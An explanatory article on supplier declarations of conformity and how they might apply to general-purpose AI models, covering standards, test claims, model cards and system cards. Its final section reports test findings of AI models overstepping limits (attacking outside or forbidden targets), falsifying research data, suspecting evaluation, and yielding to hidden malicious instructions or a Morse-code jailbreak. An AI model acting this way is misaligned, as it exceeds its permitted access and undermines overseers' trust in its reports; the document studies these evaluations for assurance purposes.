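# Supplier declarations of conformity and documentation for general-purpose AI models

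## What a supplier's declaration of conformity is

A supplier's declaration of conformity is a signed statement by the organisation responsible for a product that the product meets named requirements, which may come from a law, a technical standard or another specification. Makers of computers, cars and phone chargers issue these declarations. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the practice as by far the most common form of conformity assessment for products entering the world market. Conformity assessment means testing, inspecting, auditing or otherwise examining something to find out whether it meets requirements.

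General-purpose AI models are a newer candidate for supplier's declarations. These models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT are probably the best-known examples. A developer might declare that its model lacks some dangerous ability or refuses some class of request. The rules for declarations apply to every sector, but most of the experience with them comes from ordinary goods, where it is fairly clear how far each signed declaration can be relied on.

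### A first-party attestation

The general rules for a supplier's declaration of conformity are in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17050-1), published in 2004 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC confirmed the standard as current in October 2025.

ISO/IEC classes the declaration as a *first-party attestation*. A separate vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000 (*Conformity assessment*, 2020), defines both parts of that term. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", and it can be detailed or general. A declaration can therefore be valid and still give a buyer very little information if the requirement behind it is vague.

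The *first party* is the person or organisation that provides the object being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. The *second party* has a user's interest in the object. ISO/IEC includes purchasers, consumer groups, and regulators who act to protect consumers in this category. The *third party* is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The category depends on who controls the work, so an audit by an outside consultant acting on a company's behalf and under its direction is still a first-party activity. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that pays outside experts to attack its model under its own direction is still doing first-party testing.

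Under ISO/IEC 17050-1, a declaration is meant to give assurance that an identified object meets the listed requirements and to make clear who is responsible for that conformity. It must be based on the results of an assessment, such as testing, measurement, auditing or inspection, which the supplier or any other party may carry out. Citing an outside laboratory's results does not reduce the supplier's responsibility. The supplier is also responsible for maintaining the declaration and withdrawing it if necessary, which is harder when the product keeps changing.

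ISO/IEC only recommends that the person who reviews the assessment results be someone other than the signatory, so under the text alone, one employee could run the tests, review the results and sign the declaration. According to a note in the vocabulary standard, the assurance in a statement of conformity is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Legal force has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute that requires the declaration or a contract that refers to it.

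### The eight items and the file behind them

ISO/IEC 17050-1 lists eight things that every declaration must contain. The example below uses a phone charger sold in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how much radio noise chargers give off. The company and the details are invented.

| Required item | Entry for the charger |
|---|---|
| Unique identification of the declaration | No. 2026-114 |
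| Name and contact address of the issuer | Example Power Inc., with a street address in Austin, Texas |
| Identification of the object | USB charger, model EP-20 |
| Statement of conformity | A sentence stating that the charger conforms to the documents listed |
| Complete and clear list of requirements, with any selected options | FCC rules, Part 15, Class B limits |
| Date and place of issue | August 3, 2026, Austin |
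| Signature, name and function of the authorised person | Signature and name of the head of compliance |
| Any limitation on validity | Valid only with the cable supplied |

A supplier can fill in all eight items without including any test results. It may add the name of the laboratory, a reference to the test report and the laboratory's accreditation, but ISO/IEC makes these optional. If the supplier includes them, it must not misrepresent what they apply to. An approved variant of the conformity statement begins "As delivered", which ties the claim to the state of the product when it left the supplier. The FCC's version of the declaration is shorter. Under the rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, the supplier identifies the product, states where required that it complies, and names a responsible party located in the United States.

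The evidence goes into a separate file with its own standard, ISO/IEC 17050-2, which appeared in French as ISO/IEC's *Évaluation de la conformité* (2004). The supplier must organise the file so that a reader can trace the declaration to the documents behind it. The file contains a description of the object, the design documents, the assessment results, the methods used and the reasons for choosing them, and any deviations or waivers. It also identifies whoever did the assessment and gives their qualifications and accreditation status. Where needed, the supplier should add a risk analysis and a timetable for re-evaluation.

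For an AI model, the reasons for choosing a method may be the most informative part of such a file, since a developer can usually pick from many tests and some are much easier to pass than others. But the customer may never see those reasons. ISO/IEC requires the supplier to show the file to the competent regulator on request, to the extent that regulation calls for it. The supplier can decide whether to show it to anyone else who asks.

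ISO/IEC deprecates "self-certification", a common name for a supplier's declaration, because readers could confuse it with the work of certification bodies. Its vocabulary standard defines *certification* as attestation by a third party, so a company cannot certify itself. To avoid the same confusion, any mark on a product that refers to a declaration must not look like a certification mark. American regulators also use "certificate" for documents that suppliers issue, so a reader who sees the word "certified" has to check who did the certifying. A US lawn mower maker issues a "General Certificate of Conformity" and a toy maker a "Children's Product Certificate", but both are declarations in the ISO/IEC sense because the supplier issues them.

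### Who states what about a charger

The eCFR's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* lets the supplier of a charger like this one either make its own declaration or obtain certification. These rules cover only radio interference, so neither route shows whether the charger can catch fire. Certification involves more parties, each of which makes a different statement.

The laboratory does the *testing*, which ISO/IEC defines as the determination of one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Its report on the charger states how much noise a particular sample gave off at certain frequencies when measured in a particular way. The laboratory may add an opinion on whether the sample meets the limits, but it makes no claim about chargers manufactured later.

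The certifier attests that a product meets the rules, normally relying on measurements made by someone else. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order on laboratories and certifiers, describes how the laboratory takes the measurements and writes the report, and the certification body then reviews the report with the application and decides whether to certify. The certifier also tests samples of some certified products once they are on the market.

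*Accreditation* is a third-party attestation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific assessment activities. The accreditation body makes no statement about the charger. Accreditation covers a defined scope, so being accredited for radio measurements does not show that a laboratory can test flammability. The FCC notes that accreditation bodies do not consider national security or the other trustworthiness questions raised in its order. The FCC requires laboratories to be reassessed at least every two years, but problems can arise between reassessments.

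In June 2026, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, admitted submitting reports with data copied from other reports, according to the FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026). The agency had found 33 device identifiers that apparently relied on identical test reports, often for wholly different products. The FCC recognized the laboratory at the time, and a certification body had presumably reviewed each application too, since identifiers of this kind belong to the certification route. The laboratory's recognition was evidence that it could test devices properly, but not that anyone had tested a given device.

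The supplier's declaration is the broadest of these statements and the least independent. ISO/IEC requires that a declaration for a group of similar products cover each product in the group. Example Power would be taking responsibility for every EP-20 it sells, including those no laboratory has tested.

### When a regulator accepts the supplier's word

For the charger, the FCC accepts a *Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*. Under this procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations, the supplier makes the measurements or completes another procedure that the agency accepts, and submits data or a sample only if the agency asks. The laboratory does not need accreditation. In April 2026 the FCC considered requiring accredited laboratories for declarations too, but decided against it for the time being and kept the record open. Scanning receivers and radar detectors cannot use the declaration and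 need certification instead. Companies on the FCC's Covered List, which names equipment makers that the government treats as a national security risk, cannot use the declaration for any product, regardless of test results.

US consumer product law sets certification requirements according to who will use the product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *General Certificate of Conformity* explains that manufacturers or importers of general-use goods covered by a safety rule must certify compliance based on either a test of each product or a "reasonable testing program". The company can do the testing itself. Non-binding staff guidance suggests a written programme that senior management approves and that gives a high degree of assurance that products comply.

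For children's products, the certificate must normally rest on passing results from an outside laboratory that the CPSC has accepted, not just on the company's own tests. The CPSC accepts each laboratory only for particular rules within its accreditation, according to its *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing*. Some exceptions exist. For example, registered small-batch manufacturers can rely on in-house tests or a supplier's written assurance for some of the rules.

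Requiring outside laboratory testing changes the evidence behind the certificate, but the manufacturer or importer still issues it, and the CPSC holds that company legally responsible for doing so even if a laboratory drafted the text. The requirement also creates a dependence on the laboratories. In January 2026 the CPSC withdrew accreditation from several Chinese laboratories, saying, as quoted by the FCC, that it could not rely on "self-attestations or paper compliance alone" in countries without the rule of law.

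Companies used to keep the certificates and hand them over when the agency asked. Since July 8, 2026, importers have had to submit certificate data electronically when the goods enter the country, according to *CPSC eFiling Now Live* (2026), a notice from the customs broker Willson International.

StandardsPortal, a reference website on standards, gives the usual account of when a supplier's declaration is suitable: the market allows it, the risks of non-compliance are generally low, penalties deter violations, and people have efficient recourse when something goes wrong. Low risk cannot be the whole explanation, because the US Department of Transportation accepts declarations from the makers of motor vehicles, as NIST points out, and a car with bad brakes is far more dangerous than most toys. It seems likely that penalties and recourse are the main reasons declarations are accepted for dangerous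 products, though history and lobbying may also play a part. That makes cars the more relevant precedent for AI, but an imperfect one, because a model's failures can be much harder for outsiders to see than a brake's.

### Models, systems and evaluations

The third item in the table, the identification of the object, is easy for a charger but hard for AI, because people use the terms *AI model* and *AI system* loosely even though they mean different things. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, 43 definitions of models, and much ambiguity about the boundary between the two. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and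 the architecture that arranges them. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By these definitions, in 2023 GPT-3.5 was a model and ChatGPT was a system.

The line between model and system can decide who is at fault. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added at the system level had elicited the behaviour. The Italian data protection authority faced roughly the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to the product, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, which disclosures could not change.

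If a computer maker assembles a machine from a processor board and a power supply that each have their own authorisation, the eCFR still requires a declaration for the finished computer but can waive further testing. The waiver assumes that parts that pass separately will also pass together. That assumption is much riskier for an AI model built into someone else's product, because the product adds new instructions, tools and filters.

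In a *model evaluation*, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks or prompts, collects the outputs and scores them by some rule. In ISO/IEC terms, this is testing, and it produces a result, such as the model answering 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. The score can support a declaration of conformity only if somebody has stated what score the model must reach or stay below.

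## What a general-purpose model can be declared to conform to

ISO/IEC allows a developer to declare conformity to almost any written requirement, and the declaration can cover a process or a management system as well as a product. Two developers with very similar models could therefore both sign valid declarations, one stating only that it followed its own safety procedure and the other that its model stays under a measured limit. A buyer would learn much more about the model from the second declaration.

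### Five kinds of requirement

The requirements that a supplier might name fall roughly into five kinds. The claims in the table are invented.

| Requirement | Example of a claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier follows a process | We test every model for dangerous abilities before release, under our written safety procedure | Inspect the records |
| The supplier has published certain information | We have published a summary of the model's training data | Look for the summary |
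| The model reached a stated result under a stated test | The model answered at least 70% of these 500 chemistry questions correctly | Repeat the test |
| A measured quantity is below a threshold | The model complies with at most 1% of a defined class of harmful requests | Test a new sample of requests and estimate the rate |
| The model is "safe" or "cannot" do something | The model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon | Search for a counterexample |

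A supplier can be certain whether it followed a process, so it can sign claims about process comfortably. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 contains process requirements. As Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, it covers how an organisation manages its AI work and is not a technical specification for any individual system.

A process claim can be accurate even when the process is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of developers' safety policies, discusses a developer that promised deeper testing whenever early tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The developer listed several ways to bring out a model's full abilities, including careful prompting, extra training and access to tools, but it got half marks on this point because it had not shown that its efforts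 would match those of people trying to misuse the model. It could follow its policy fully and still stop testing too early.

Claims to have published information are even easier to check, but a supplier that publishes its test results conforms however alarming they are.

People often confuse claims about test results with claims about thresholds because they look alike. A test result records which questions the model got right in a particular run. A threshold claim is more like the limit on a charger's radio noise. It concerns a quantity that the test only samples, so the supplier has to infer the true rate and allow for error. For a buyer who wants to know how a model behaves, a threshold claim is probably the most useful of the five, provided the supplier defines what it measured.

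"Safe" is the weakest requirement, although ISO/IEC's definition of a specified requirement does not clearly exclude it. To make the word testable, somebody has to decide who should be safe, in what use, and how much risk may remain, which usually means replacing "safe" with a threshold or a process.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If a model writes a working program that breaks into a test computer, that single success shows it has the ability to do so. Failures are much less informative. Even after a thousand failed attempts, different wording, more tries, better tools or some extra training might have worked, and no finite number of failures can rule out every such possibility for a model that accepts any text.

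Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has observed that models often succeed with tools or other support at tasks they fail without them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites this observation and concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". If a supplier declares that a model lacks an ability after only a weak attempt to elicit it, the declaration mostly describes the supplier's testing.

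*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an AI system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. Presumably the developer had tested requests about bombs, but not in Morse code. More generally, according to the paper, testers cannot yet show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency.

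Apparent successes also need checking, because the model may have seen the test questions during training or the grader may have mistaken a useless answer for a good one. A real success shows that the model can do the task, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that it provides little information about how reliably the model will succeed or when it will attempt the task at all.

Gaps in testing create uncertainty about a claim that a model "cannot" do something, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is right that they do not prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk, partly because evaluators generally test individual tools, while real work might involve several AI systems together.

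The asymmetry between refuting a claim and supporting it matters less for claims about rates. One harmful answer refutes the claim that a model never complies with harmful requests, but a few harmful answers can be consistent with the claim that it complies at most 1% of the time. A finite test can also support the 1% claim, within a margin of error, if the tested requests are a fair sample of those the claim covers.

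### A self-assessment of a narrow system

Autischer and colleagues tried this kind of assessment on RIOT, a system much simpler than a general-purpose model. RIOT is an art installation in which a webcam records a viewer's face and the film on the screen changes with the viewer's apparent emotions. They assessed it against the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is essentially a long questionnaire about six dimensions of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

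In earlier work, they had found that the installation's emotion recognition software did not meet the catalogue's requirements and that nobody was maintaining it any more. So they rebuilt the model, checked that it behaved roughly like the original, and began to fix it. The rebuilt model classified faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise, and was correct about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

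The existing documentation was mostly about accuracy. When the researchers tested the model themselves, they found that its confidence was only about 27% even when it was right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also found that the training images showed mostly white, middle-aged people, and that the original data had no demographic labels, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness.

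The researchers added images, labelled them by gender, race and age, and trained a larger network. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above the required minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 78.7%. Accuracy still differed by up to 7.85 percentage points between racial groups, which the researchers judged acceptable. They concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. They did not have time to assess the other four dimensions, some of which they had also rated as medium risk.

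The exercise clearly improved the system, and it makes a good case for testing a product instead of only reading its documents. The pass is less impressive, because the same model would have failed if the minimum had been 70%. Confidence rose to 78.7%, but if that is an average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident, since it is right only about 68% of the time.

Autischer and colleagues assessed their own system thoroughly on two dimensions, but this gave it no legal status. They identify two gaps between their exercise and legal conformity under the EU's AI Act. First, the harmonised standards for the Act were still unfinished. These European standards give a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal, and testing could not earn that presumption without them. Second, the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it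 does not count as the assessment procedure that the Act requires before a supplier can sign an EU declaration of conformity.

### Fit for what purpose?

The improved model did badly on one group, people aged 70 and over, for whom its accuracy was only 45.61%. The researchers accepted this because they could not find more training images and because elderly people were not the main audience for the installation. They added that for other uses, somebody would have to fix the problem before certification. A care home that wanted to monitor its residents' moods, for example, should not accept that accuracy.

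The researchers could make this decision because they knew what the system was for. The supplier of a general-purpose model usually does not. One customer may use the model to draft wedding speeches and another to summarise medical records, where an error rate that is harmless in a speech could be dangerous. "Fit for purpose" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the purpose. Listing the permitted uses does not help much, because the list would be very long and each use would need its own performance standard.

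Computers are also general-purpose products, and their makers sign declarations about things like radio interference, where the limits apply however the computer is used. An AI supplier can do something similar by choosing requirements that matter across most uses, such as a limit on compliance with harmful requests. But whether a request is harmful can still depend on its purpose. A company that trains its staff to recognise fraudulent emails, for example, has a legitimate reason to ask a model for examples. A company that builds a product for a particular job, such as summarising medical records, is in a much better position than the model's supplier to declare the product fit for that job.

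### Drafting a declaration for version V

Suppose a developer, Example Models Inc., wants to declare that version V of its model rarely helps with phishing (sending messages that trick people into revealing passwords). It chooses the requirement that V complies with at most 1% of the requests in set T under conditions C. T contains all requests in English for a ready-to-send phishing message, and the company tests a sample of them. C is a written list of test settings. The declaration has the eight fields that ISO/IEC requires.

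| Field | Entry | Can the supplier fill it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identification of the declaration | No. 2026-031 | Yes |
| Name and contact address of the issuer | Example Models Inc., with a street address in Denver, Colorado | Yes |
| Identification of the object | Model version V, with a digital fingerprint of the file that holds its parameters | Yes for the model, only partly for the service that customers use |
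| Statement of conformity | The object described above conforms to the requirements of the document listed below | Yes |
| List of requirements | Example Models Specification 7, November 2026: compliance with at most 1% of requests in set T under conditions C | Yes for the 1%, only partly for T, C and "compliance" |
| Date and place of issue | December 1, 2026, Denver | Yes |
| Signature, name and function | Signature and name of the head of safety | Yes |
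| Any limitation on validity | Valid only under conditions C and only for unmodified copies of V | Only for the limits that the supplier knows about |

The administrative fields are as easy to fill in as they were for the charger. The company can write Specification 7 itself, because a specified requirement only has to be stated. The object and the requirement are the difficult parts.

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. A fingerprint identifies a model's parameters better than a model number identifies a charger. But most customers reach a model through an online service, where the supplier adds instructions and filters that affect what the model refuses. If the filters were on during the test, the supplier tested an AI system, not just the model, and has to identify the filters too. The optional "As delivered"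 wording also fits online models poorly, because the supplier keeps running the model and can change it at any time.

Example Models defines set T by a description rather than a fixed list of prompts. The description covers the requests that people worry about, but its boundary is unclear. For instance, it is hard to say whether T includes a request to write a stern reminder from a bank with a link to a login page. A fixed list would be exact, but the declaration would then cover only the listed prompts, and a developer could train its model to refuse those and little else.

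The 1% is also an average over T, so it can hide a serious weakness. If requests in Morse code made up half a percent of T, the model could comply with all of them and still conform. The declaration would not cover Morse code at all if the company excluded it from T.

How often a model is found to comply with harmful requests depends on who grades its answers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports 225 attempts to get harmful answers out of Claude Sonnet 4. An automated grader counted 40% of the attempts as successful, but one of the researchers read all of those answers and found no usable harmful content. The grader had often counted neatly structured refusals as successes. Two other automated graders, using a published scoring guide, put the rate at 11.6% and 4.9%.

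Only the human reading would have put that model under a 1% limit. That reading is not obviously right, since one person did it and kept no record of the individual decisions. But Specification 7 clearly has to name the grader and the scoring rule, because the 1% limit means very little without them.

Conditions C should include the language, the tools available to the model, the setting that controls how random its answers are, and whether testers may use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The company can specify these conditions exactly, but it cannot make users stay within them, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to go outside them.

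The number of attempts also matters. If a model has an independent 1% chance of complying on each attempt, someone who makes the same request 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one phishing message. A careful version of C would state whether the 1% applies to each attempt or to each request after several attempts.

### Properties that a proof can cover

For some software, a supplier can prove that certain properties hold instead of relying on a sample of tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A program that passes a fuzz test might still fail on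 the next input, as might an AI model that passes its tests. During the work, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

A proof covers all the inputs at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries. The proofs guarantee that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The core of Rocq, a program for checking proofs, verified each proof, so users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning.

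The guarantee applies only to programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and it does not show that the libraries have no other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, an article for the company Runtime Verification, stress that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck. Still, a supplier could support a declaration with one of these proofs and define every term in the requirement exactly.

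Nobody has a comparable proof for the open-ended behaviour of a general-purpose model. Such a proof needs a property with an exact definition, like "exits without crashing", and "does not help with phishing" has none. No one has written a formal rule that identifies every message that would help a fraudster, and whether a message would help probably depends in part on who receives it. The number of possible inputs is not the main obstacle. There are also far more possible 64 MB files than anyone could test, and the existing proofs cover them by reasoning about the program's instructions.

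Even with a perfect definition, the model would be hard to reason about because its behaviour comes from a huge number of trained parameters rather than steps a programmer wrote. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, explains that language models are partly random and work in natural language, both of which make classical formal methods hard to apply directly.

Researchers have proved some narrower things:

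- *BEAVER* (2025) presents a method that accounts for every output whose probability is above a chosen tolerance, although most people in the field had considered sound verification infeasible for models of this size.
- *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability that a model will give a harmful output to one fixed prompt.
- *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) provides guarantees for classifiers that screen text for harm, but only for the classifier's final stage and for the categories of harm that the researchers supplied.

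A supplier could cite results like these in a declaration, and they would be stronger evidence than a sample of the same behaviour. But they cover far less than the claim about version V, because a bound for one prompt leaves out every other way of asking for a phishing message, and T contains an enormous number of them.

Some "cannot" claims are true because of how a system is built. The emotion recognition model can output only four labels, so it is clear without testing that it cannot write a phishing email. A general-purpose model can output any text, so its design rules out very little, but the software around it can rule out more. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes monitors that check an AI agent's behaviour against formal rules while it runs, adding only milliseconds per rule. With a suitable monitor, Example Models might be able to prove that its agent cannot email anyone outside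 a customer's company. That would be useful to declare about the AI system, but version V could still write a phishing message for someone else to send.

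## Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Most of what developers publish about their models is documentation, which reports what the supplier built, tested and found. A declaration goes further and commits the signer to a claim about the model. Suppose Example Models reports that version V complied with 0.5% of the phishing requests in one test. If the test took place and the company counted correctly, the report is true even if V later complies with 5% of a much larger sample from set T. But a declaration that V complies with at most 1% of the requests in T would then almost certainly be false.

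Good documentation can still be more useful to a buyer than a declaration, which may contain no test results. But the buyer has to decide whether the documented results are good enough, because the supplier has not committed itself to saying that they are.

### Typical values and guaranteed values

Makers of electronic components put both kinds of statement into one document, the datasheet. The table shows four lines from the datasheet of a fictional voltage regulator, a chip that turns a varying input voltage into a steady 5 volts.

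| Line in the datasheet | Example | What the maker commits to | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical value | Output of 5.00 V | Nothing, though most chips will be close | Benchmark score |
| Guaranteed limits | Output between 4.80 V and 5.20 V | Every chip meets the limits under the test conditions | Usually none |
| Test conditions | 25 °C, 10 V input, 0.5 A load | The limits apply under these conditions | Model version, settings, tools and safeguards, if the developer states them |
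| Absolute maximum rating | Input of 35 V | Nothing above 35 V, where the chip may suffer permanent damage | List of prohibited or unsuitable uses |

An engineer who measures 5.3 V under the stated conditions can return the chip, but cannot complain if a circuit works only at exactly 5.00 V, because the maker never promised that value.

Documents about AI models mostly give typical values, in the sense used in electronics datasheets. A benchmark score describes how a model did on one set of questions, and developers rarely commit to a minimum score on the next set. They state test conditions with varying care. Their lists of prohibited uses somewhat resemble a chip's absolute maximum ratings, such as the voltage above which it can be destroyed, except that a model may perform a prohibited task very well.

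Guaranteed limits are rare partly for a technical reason. A chip maker can measure on the production line how much its chips differ from one another, which is only slightly. Copies of a model are identical, but the model's behaviour varies with the prompt, and nobody can measure that variation over every possible prompt. A developer could still guarantee a rate over a defined class of prompts, as Example Models wants to do. Developers seldom try, probably in part because few customers or regulators have insisted on it.

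### From datasets to services

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets*, an idea borrowed from electronics. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), an article written mostly by IBM researchers, describes such a datasheet as covering where the data came from, its main characteristics, any relevant regulations, and more subjective matters such as possible bias and suggested uses. The datasheet is meant to tell people who train models on the data what they could not easily see for themselves. A datasheet for RIOT's training images might have warned users of the demographic gaps that Autischer and colleagues had to discover on their own.

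*Model cards*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, do a similar job for trained models. A card describes the model's intended uses, how the developer evaluated it, and its results under various conditions, such as separate scores for different age groups. RIOT's poor accuracy for elderly people is the kind of result a model card should include.

FactSheets were the first proposal to carry the supplier's declaration of conformity over to AI. The IBM team posted a preprint in 2018, before model cards appeared. A FactSheet is a long list of questions for the supplier in five groups:

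- **Statement of purpose:** who the supplier is, what the service does, who should use it and for what.
- **Basic performance:** the test data, the methods, the reasons for choosing particular metrics, the results, and whether a third party has tested the service or could verify the figures.
- **Safety:** known risks, checks for bias, whether people can understand the outputs, and how the service copes when the data change.
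- **Security:** how someone could attack or abuse the service, which uses do not suit it, and what the supplier will do after a breach.
- **Lineage:** the training data, the training methods and the history of updates, which an auditor would need after something had gone wrong.

Arnold and colleagues proposed documenting AI services rather than individual models. Their example is a speech translation service, which may combine separate models for recognising speech, translating it and speaking the result. They argued that application developers use the service and do not work directly with the models inside it. These developers also often know much less about machine learning than the supplier's data scientists, so they need standardised information. Finally, a system can be unsafe even if its components are safe, or safe despite containing unsafe ones.

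Documenting each service works well for online products, but less well for a general-purpose model that hundreds of other companies build on, because each company runs a different service. Arnold and colleagues suggested that a company combining parts from several suppliers could include the FactSheets for those parts in its own.

A supplier may add results to a FactSheet but not remove them, and any change to the service requires a new version. The ban on removal would stop a supplier from deleting an embarrassing result, but not from leaving it out initially. The supplier may also answer "Proprietary" to questions in the first group, including one about the algorithms. In the article's example, a company that detects fraudulent health insurance claims does not want to reveal its algorithm, but should still name the general type and provide sample outputs with explanations.

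By ISO/IEC's definition, a completed FactSheet is not a declaration of conformity. The supplier has to describe its tests and their results, but does not have to name a requirement and state that the service meets it. A FactSheet is closer to the supporting file in ISO/IEC 17050-2, except that customers can read it. Arnold and colleagues seem to have seen this as a starting point. They expected FactSheets to refer to standard test protocols once these existed, and thought the documents could form the basis of service level agreements, contracts in which a supplier promises a level of performance.

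### Two system cards from September 2026

The largest AI companies now release new models with *system cards*, long reports on a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1 and is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later.

Anthropic and OpenAI both take some care to identify what they tested. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic states which one it used for each evaluation. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect its products, and notes where it did so.

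The table sorts some of the claims in the two cards. Gray Swan builds automated attacks on AI systems, and METR is a nonprofit that evaluates models. A 95% interval is a range that allows for chance in the choice of test items.

| Claim | Number | Conditions | Uncertainty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses known jailbreaks | Refusal rates in three risk areas | Fixed set of prompts, production safeguards off | 95% intervals | None reported |
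| Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in content it reads | Attack success rate of 8.5% | 1,810 curated attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | Described as an estimate | Gray Swan ran the test |
| Astra rarely oversteps in coding work | 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks | Simulation based on OpenAI's internal tasks, judged by an AI monitor | Warning that outside use differs | None reported |
| Astra rarely falsifies research data | 17 of 10,000 runs | One simulated research task, near-final version | Warning that Astra often suspected a test | Apollo Research ran the test |
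| Mythos 5.1 can answer hard virology questions | Score of 0.58, against 0.221 for experts | Updated version of an existing test | 95% interval | Outside groups wrote the test |
| Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | No single deciding number | Several tests and expert exercises | "Some uncertainty" | Outside experts took part |
| Mythos 5.1 poses a low risk from automated AI research | Limit of a twofold acceleration | Internal measures and comparison with staff | Not quantified | METR's findings were consistent |

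The first five claims are measurements, and the last two are judgements that draw on measurements. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house.

Many of the measurements come from tests that the companies deliberately made hard. OpenAI built one set of prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Such a test can show whether a new model improves on the last one. Example Models could not use it to support the claim about version V, because a score on selected hard cases does not estimate a rate over all the requests in T.

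Small differences in test conditions can greatly change the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A model card that gave only one of these figures would have misled readers, even though the figure was accurate.

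OpenAI is cautious about Astra's perfect scores. In one test, it placed a tempting but forbidden target near a very hard task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the test involved only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In about half of the runs at the highest effort setting, it found signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

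The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, is much less cautious and presents Astra as the smartest and best-aligned model in the world. The alignment tests in the card mostly compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models, so they could not support that claim whatever the results.

Anthropic's judgements about weapons show how a company draws a conclusion from test scores. Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. These and other results supported the view that the model may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic already treated earlier models as having that ability and applied matching safeguards.

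The higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, has no comparable cut-off. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and the median among biologists was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third expert gave it 0. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. Those reasons are sensible, but another company could decide differently on the same evidence.

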